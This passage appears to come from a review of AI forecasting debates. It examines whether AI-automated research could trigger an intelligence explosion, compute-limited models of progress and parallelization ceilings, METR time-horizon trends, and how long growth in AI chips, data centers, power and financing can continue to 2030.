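| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

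The February date deserves the least weight. A model that gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance is probably wrong about something, and keeping only the few simulations that match the speed-up doesn't identify the error. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The other methods are simpler, but they rely heavily on recent data from one company, some of it employees' reports of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they had not firmly concluded why their model had failed.

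Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not all as far. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but had not ruled out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to one model Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold. If the overall pace of progress doubled, everything else would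 account for a factor of about 1.6.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report, which reached 12-fold in an informal poll. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But the alternative was going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than working without AI, so the answer understates AI's total contribution. The true speed-up is probably somewhere between 1.3 and 12.

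He adds that even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms experts in every field, since other fields may need data that AI research cannot supply. METR's findings provide little evidence about that step.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. More capable AI now seems to add more research labor, and additional research effort seems to produce somewhat more progress, than he had thought.

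Davidson changed his mind least about the link between labor and total research effort. Progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against the view that extra labor is almost useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also become useful only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If so, a fixed stock of chips would slow the discovery of better software too. Davidson considers both possibilities plausible and says an intelligence explosion may or may not happen.

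## The view that compute remains the limit on progress

A fifth group of forecasters doubts that extra researchers would speed up progress if the stock of chips stayed the same, as a software intelligence explosion requires. AI research consists largely of experiments that run on chips, so a company with a million artificial researchers and no new chips would mainly accumulate ideas waiting to be tested. On this view, compute sets the pace of progress both before and after general AI arrives.

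### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned this idea into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, starting from two exponential trends. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research and development compute, which they reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, grew at nearly the same rate.

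Their model connects the trends with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes capability depend on effective compute through an unspecified function F. In the second equation, experiments produce better algorithms. The constant λ sets how much additional experiments help, and the constant β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve.

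In the second equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is experiment compute. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, while slower growth in E^λ has the opposite effect. Growth therefore settles at the rate where A^β and E^λ rise together, with algorithmic efficiency growing λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Whitfill and his coauthors estimate that at recent growth rates, half of any adjustment toward this balance takes only months.

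If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

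These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving them turns fourfold yearly growth into twofold growth. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14. Slower growth in compute holds back progress both by slowing the growth of training runs and by limiting the experiments researchers can run to make training more efficient.

### A test on two families of models

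The model predicts that if algorithms stay the same, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that were trained with almost the same methods and differ mainly in compute.

The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. The fit explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use the extra compute. After the researchers adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. The adjusted slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

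The test has several weaknesses. It covers only two model families. The researchers inferred most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does. Some flattening also remained after the adjustment. They used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to what Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

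A larger problem is that the test concerns only the first equation. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that more training compute produces a more capable model. They disagree about the second equation, in which experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Comparing models that share the same algorithms can't resolve that disagreement. The two historical trends don't resolve it either, because the number of researchers also grew steadily over the same years.

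### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at the level projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterward.

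| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains when growth slows. If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was five years away takes ten. The 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so after the slowdown begins it has to grow more to reach the same length.

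The forecast also assumes that growth in compute will continue to lengthen time horizons at the same rate. In an appendix, the researchers instead model diminishing returns to compute, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. Under that model, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

### What METR has measured since

AI is already well ahead of these dates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about ten hours by November 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models could by then do most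 of METR's tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update added much longer tasks, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week. The time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

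A work month is a little over four work weeks, so reaching month-long tasks would take about two more doublings. AI would complete such tasks by mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or by early 2028 if each takes seven. For the 2033 forecast to come true, the two doublings would have to take about six years in total.

The recent pace also contradicts the idea that compute growth alone determines progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the time horizon were still growing about as fast as compute, compute would also have to be growing tenfold a year. The spending growth that Epoch AI reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing for cheaper compute, implies that compute is growing only 4.5- to sixfold a year. That could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

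Davidson thinks some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. If so, the relationship between compute and capability may have changed but not disappeared. Halving compute growth would then bring the time horizon back to doubling about every seven months, the pace Whitfill and his coauthors took as normal.

The time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the steady growth before 2025 came from systems moving through this easier range, so the old trend may overstate how much compute helps at longer horizons.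 The uneven scale can't explain the acceleration since GPT-5, because GPT-5 was already past the easier range.

In ordinary work, AI has much further to go. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on context and on other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from AI developers. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-world figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

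Going from 16 minutes to a work month takes a little over nine doublings, which is almost three years at 3.6 months per doubling and more than five years at seven. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. A slowdown in compute around 2028 could therefore still delay AI that reliably does a month of ordinary work, although the slowdown would come too late to affect most of the milestones on METR's own tasks.

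### The assumption about labor

The forecast depends on the assumption that research labor does not limit algorithmic progress. In the basic model, adding human or AI researchers has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. They present their forecast as valid only until such an explosion begins.

The paper's appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. Based on estimates for OpenAI, it gives labor about two thirds of the weight in research and experiment compute one third, and assumes the company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

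The result barely changes, even though labor is weighted twice as heavily as compute, because the human workforce grows so slowly. AI systems doing research could multiply much faster. If compute growth slowed from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend, according to the appendix's formula.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that much larger increases are possible. It estimates that once AI can do all AI research, efficiency improvements at even the current pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold. If no chips were added for experiments, the appendix's formula implies that a workforce 100 times as large would eventually make algorithms about 19 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The time horizon would be about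 four times as long, which is a large gain but not an intelligence explosion.

The same estimates imply that extra copies alone could not sustain an explosion. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of the workforce would produce about 0.64 doublings of efficiency, and an explosion needs more than one. But the formula assumes that labor can replace compute equally well at any scale, and estimates of how well it can vary widely. The formula also leaves out any improvement in the researchers' judgment.

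Judgment matters most when experiments are scarce, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same chips. It is also the skill AI systems have been weakest at. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models are improving, though, since all of them fell clearly short a year earlier and the best attempt is now borderline.

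### How many researchers can work at once

Even where labor can replace compute, research may not be able to use an unlimited amount of labor, as Sandberg suspected. Trammell (2026) includes this possible limit in a model of economic growth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard growth models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell thinks is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its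 productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people can use productively at one time. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets a project use more compute. Trammell believes that in the past the ceiling rose fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. If automation makes researchers abundant, the ceiling could become the tighter limit instead.

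Two features of AI research keep the ceiling finite. First, experiments take time because many computations have to wait for earlier ones, which Trammell calls serial depth. If a training run takes a month, a company with 1,000 times as many chips can do 1,000 runs side by side, but still only 12 in a row each year. Faster chips or better methods would shorten each run, while more chips of the same kind would mostly add runs. Second, there are too many possible models for a company to skip the sequence by trying them all. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far more than anyone could store.

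The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. This should be much easier for AI systems than for people, since AI systems can start with identical knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply when AI takes over research. After that, however, the number of AI researchers could keep growing faster than the ceiling.

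The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, an explosion happens more gradually. If it only just keeps pace with the difficulty, automation may speed up growth, but it stays exponential.

The table shows these outcomes for a case in which, without a ceiling, each doubling of research effort would produce two doublings of software efficiency. The stock of chips is fixed, the first doubling takes one month, and the ceiling starts equal to the number of researchers.

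| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.71 months | 3.3 months | Explosion at full speed |
| 0.75 | 0.84 months | 5.2 months | Slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 1 month | 10 months | Exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 1.19 months | 25 months | Growth slows down |

Even in the last row, software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in roughly two years. The ceiling could prevent runaway growth and still allow very fast progress, if research is already fast when the ceiling starts to matter.

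Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when additional agents start to repeat one another's work, and to what extent better coordination tools can delay this.

His limit applies only to the number of researchers, so AI could still speed up research in other ways. Each AI researcher could become more intelligent and develop better research taste, as in the AI Futures Model. AI researchers would presumably not leave to found competing companies, and some growth models suggest that retaining them would help progress considerably. Developers could also make AI researchers think less alike than people do, although at present they think much more alike. Trammell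 illustrates the value of such variety by remarking that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### The reply from those who expect an explosion

Forethought bases its case for an explosion on the historical record, in which software seems to have improved faster than research effort grew. Trammell accepts that such evidence matters, since slower improvement would rule out an explosion in his model too. But he argues that faster improvement doesn't guarantee one, because past researchers rarely reached the ceiling.

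Forecasters who expect an explosion can now also cite the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

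Davidson counts the doubling against the strongest versions of the compute-limited view. It also counts against the basic model of Whitfill and his coauthors, in which labor has no role.

Tadepalli's objection, that Anthropic may have sped up the growth of its experiment compute, could only partly save the model. Suppose training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and training and experiment compute both used to grow 3.3-fold a year. If training compute kept growing at that rate, experiment compute would have to grow about 35-fold a year to double the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. But at the low end of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast, growth of about sevenfold a year would be enough.

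The doubling is much weaker evidence about limits that appear later, such as Trammell's ceiling, which would matter only once there were far more AI researchers than there are now. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without an explosion. If slower chip growth had halved the underlying pace, this gain would still keep progress at 1 to 1.5 times its present rate.

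## How long can compute keep growing this fast?

Each of the five views depends on how fast compute grows, and several forecasts assume that growth will slow around 2030. A slowdown would delay the forecast dates by years and lengthen the doubling time of AI's time horizon. It would not affect every measure of compute at once, because training runs, the world's stock of chips, yearly additions to that stock, and the largest data centers face different limits.

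### The latest measurements

The table measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and from its related databases.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 times since 2020 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
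| World stock of AI chips | 3.3 times since 2022 | 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Chips added each year | 2.5 times since 2024 | About 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 |
| Largest single site | 3.3 times since August 2024 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4 times in 2024 and in 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |

The training figure is the most out of date. Developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025, so the fivefold trend is based mostly on older models. If it has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the hardware for a run of roughly that size. It could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 30% of its peak speed, and twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic.

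The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, but it may soon fall behind that trend. The largest site planned for January 2028 in Epoch AI's database is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while the trend implies about 5 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the database covers 44% of the world's AI compute, so a larger project could be missing from it.

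### Why growth in the stock is slowing

Emberson estimated the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of computing power by fitting a trend to quarterly chip sales, which surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The computing power sold grew sixfold in 2023, then 2.5-fold a year for the next two years, an average of 3.3-fold a year.

Suppose the stock of compute starts at 1 and grows 3.3-fold in the first year, which means adding 2.3. If additions then grow 2.5-fold every year, the stock's growth falls toward 2.5-fold a year.

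| Year | Added during the year | Stock at the end | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 14.4 | 23.4 | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 35.9 | 59.4 | 2.5 times |

The stock of computing capacity adjusts quickly because most of it is always new. The 2.6-fold rise that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 suggests that most of the adjustment is over. Epoch AI also found some evidence that additions are slowing further, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

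Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power added each year. Performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at that rate, 70% a year. If spending stopped growing, additions would still grow 1.49-fold a year, and the total stock of computing power would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

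These calculations don't subtract chips that wear out, and neither does Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. This makes little difference while most chips are under two years old, but after several years of flat spending, the stock would grow more slowly than the calculations suggest.

### The leading labs' share

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock only tripled, which was possible because other companies held most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, the five labs had about 38% of the roughly 16 million then operating. This share is uncertain, partly because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much of those companies' hardware goes to their AI labs. It also depends on how long chips take to install.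 If they take six months instead of three, only about 12 million were operating and the five labs had about half of them.

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that within a few years, leading AI companies will no longer be able to grow their compute by taking a larger share of the world's total. In his example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. With the more recent figure for world growth, they would reach 80% sooner.

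| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 times | 2.5 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |

The last row is close to what the two companies' recent spending implies. The labs may find it hard to reach 80%, because cloud companies have committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and other customers need chips for image generation, biology and recommending content. But the labs can pay some of those customers for their capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

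Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to keep growing fourfold a year, the amount added each year would also have to grow fourfold. With performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. The table starts from You's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027.

| Year | Spending needed for fourfold growth | Spending needed for 2.5-fold growth |
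|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so fourfold growth would take more than a sixth of it by 2030. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Even the present 2.5-fold rate would take over 4% by 2030, a very large share for one kind of equipment.

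A lab can make its training runs grow faster than its total compute by giving them a larger share of it. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Tripling that share would sustain fivefold growth a year in training compute for about eight months with no new chips, though it would leave fewer chips for experiments.

### Lead times

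A separate Epoch AI analysis, written when OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next step. Each takes longer than the last because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build.

| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
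|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times therefore grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. The shift is about five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than 100 times $15 billion, because the delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. The estimate is sensitive to how much lead times lengthen, and Epoch AI thought they might lengthen by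 only four months for each tenfold increase.

So far investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. Companies have also built data centers faster than expected. The analysis's forecast for Hyperion was late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI's current date. Gigawatt-scale data centers now take about two years to build.

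Chip factories are harder to speed up. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) writes that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 70% in 2027, although its customers' forecasts point to growth of 100%. The difference is more than $100 billion of equipment that Nvidia's suppliers cannot produce in time. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, Nvidia would sell 2.5 times as much computing power as in 2026 with 70% more revenue, and three times as much with 100% more. In 2027, factory capacity rather than investment will probably limit growth in the computing power added each year to its present rate.

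### Physical limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
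| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because each step must wait for the one before, and developers gain little from processing ever more data in a single step. The research that *GATE* cites gives a lower figure for a similar limit. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint and chip production as the second.

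The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also expected that by 2030 the best-supplied US company would be able to gather about 8 gigawatts across many sites for one run.

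Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 now looks easier than it did in 2024. Grok 4's training compute was well above the trend of fourfold growth a year, so the largest run needs to grow only about threefold a year from there. Power capacity has also grown faster than the study assumed. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast a total in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If it succeeds, it will have more power in 2027 than the study expected any company to gather for a single run by 2030, though much of that power will be used to serve customers.

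Chip production may be sufficient even if spending stops growing after 2026. If annual additions of computing capacity grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat, the world will have about 450 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, before subtracting worn-out chips. The study's low estimate of 20 million chips for a single run, enough for about 10²⁹ FLOP, would be under 5% of that stock. Its central estimate of 100 million, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be 22%, which is more than OpenAI's share today. Further spending growth therefore matters mainly for runs beyond 10³⁰ FLOP and for the number of AI systems that can work at once.

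The study was less accurate about which constraint would limit growth first. Nvidia's biggest shortage is of memory chips, and suppliers are raising prices. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Higher prices also make spending a less reliable measure of how much compute companies are adding. Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion, and $20 billion of that covers higher prices for memory and other components (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

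Power could still become the tighter constraint. Amazon's cloud division has sold most of its large-scale capacity for 2027 and part of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. In November 2026, DCD also reported that local votes across the United States had approved moratoria and other restrictions on data centers. Developers can build elsewhere, but replacing a lost site is slow because the new one needs a power connection and permits.

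### Paying for it

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses earned, but that is ending. Arete Research, an equity research firm, expects capital spending to take nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

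S&P Global Ratings forecasts that capital spending at six companies, the four above plus Oracle and SpaceX, will exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's report *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). S&P expects their combined free operating cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Further growth will therefore depend more on lenders and shareholders than past growth did.

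Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in compute. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. Google backs the rent on the data centers in a similar way.

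Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports that for the next year or two, but a fall in demand would hurt Broadcom's and Google's finances just when lenders called on their guarantees, because both companies sell or rent out AI hardware. The partners also want to extend this financing arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build a one-gigawatt data center, that would cost at least $760 billion, about 15 times what lenders have provided for Anthropic's program.

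The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030, which could require almost $7 trillion. If the six companies in S&P's forecast kept their budgets at $1.3 trillion a year, they would spend $5.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Investors could therefore finance most of McKinsey's projection without any further growth in annual spending. Fourfold growth in compute, however, would need far more money than investors have so far shown they will provide.

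### The case for continued growth

Optimists point first to revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Their combined revenue is only a tenth of the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026, but it is growing several times as fast as that spending. Demand for the labs' models also seems to exceed supply. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that models process grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough because much of that text may come from small models that need less compute.

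Long-term contracts give the hyperscalers some protection. *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business had a backlog of $514 billion in signed contracts by July, and that investors had stopped asking whether Google could afford its data centers and begun asking whether it could build them fast enough. However, the contracts offer protection only if the customers can pay. If much of the backlog comes from AI companies that have yet to earn the money, it adds little evidence beyond those companies' own growth forecasts.

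New suppliers could also ease the shortage. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That equals about 15% of the computing power that all chipmakers added in 2025. But these chips need the same scarce memory as Nvidia's, so lower output from other suppliers may offset part of the gain.

The most ambitious argument is that AI will speed up economic growth enough to pay for its own chips. In *GATE*, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would pass that level, roughly $10 trillion, in 2030 if it grew 2.7-fold a year, or in 2032 if it grew 1.7-fold a year. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 23% a year, as in *GATE*'s default scenario, and chips kept improving at their present rate, the amount of compute added each year would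 grow about 1.8-fold annually.

Faster economic growth could prolong the fast growth of compute by a few years. It could not keep compute growing fourfold a year unless world output nearly tripled every year or chips improved much faster. AI might help with both by designing better chips and speeding up construction, but it would have to do so before about 2030, while factories ordered in 2027 were still being built.

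### What to watch by 2028

Several measurements will show which case is right. The fast column in the table extends present trends, with training runs growing fivefold a year. In the slow column, spending stops growing after 2027, and training runs grow only 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026.

| Measurement | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold in 2028 | 2.5 times or more | About 1.5 times |
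| The six companies' capital spending in 2028 | Above $2 trillion | About $1.3 trillion |
| Largest site in January 2028 | About 5 million H100-equivalents | 3.7 million or fewer |
| Largest training run by mid-2028 | About 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Chip sales are the best single indicator of compute growth. Epoch AI updates its estimates of them every quarter, and spending figures are less useful because they include price increases. Training runs are the worst indicator because developers may not disclose them. Chip sales can still mislead for a few quarters when one generation of chips replaces another.

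OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute will help show how long fast growth at the frontier can last. If the two labs keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock grows about 2.6-fold, they will hold a little over 40% of it by the end of 2027. At those rates, they would reach 80% about 16 months later. If their share is still near 20% at the end of 2027, their growth will have slowed to the industry's rate, but they will have more room to speed up again.

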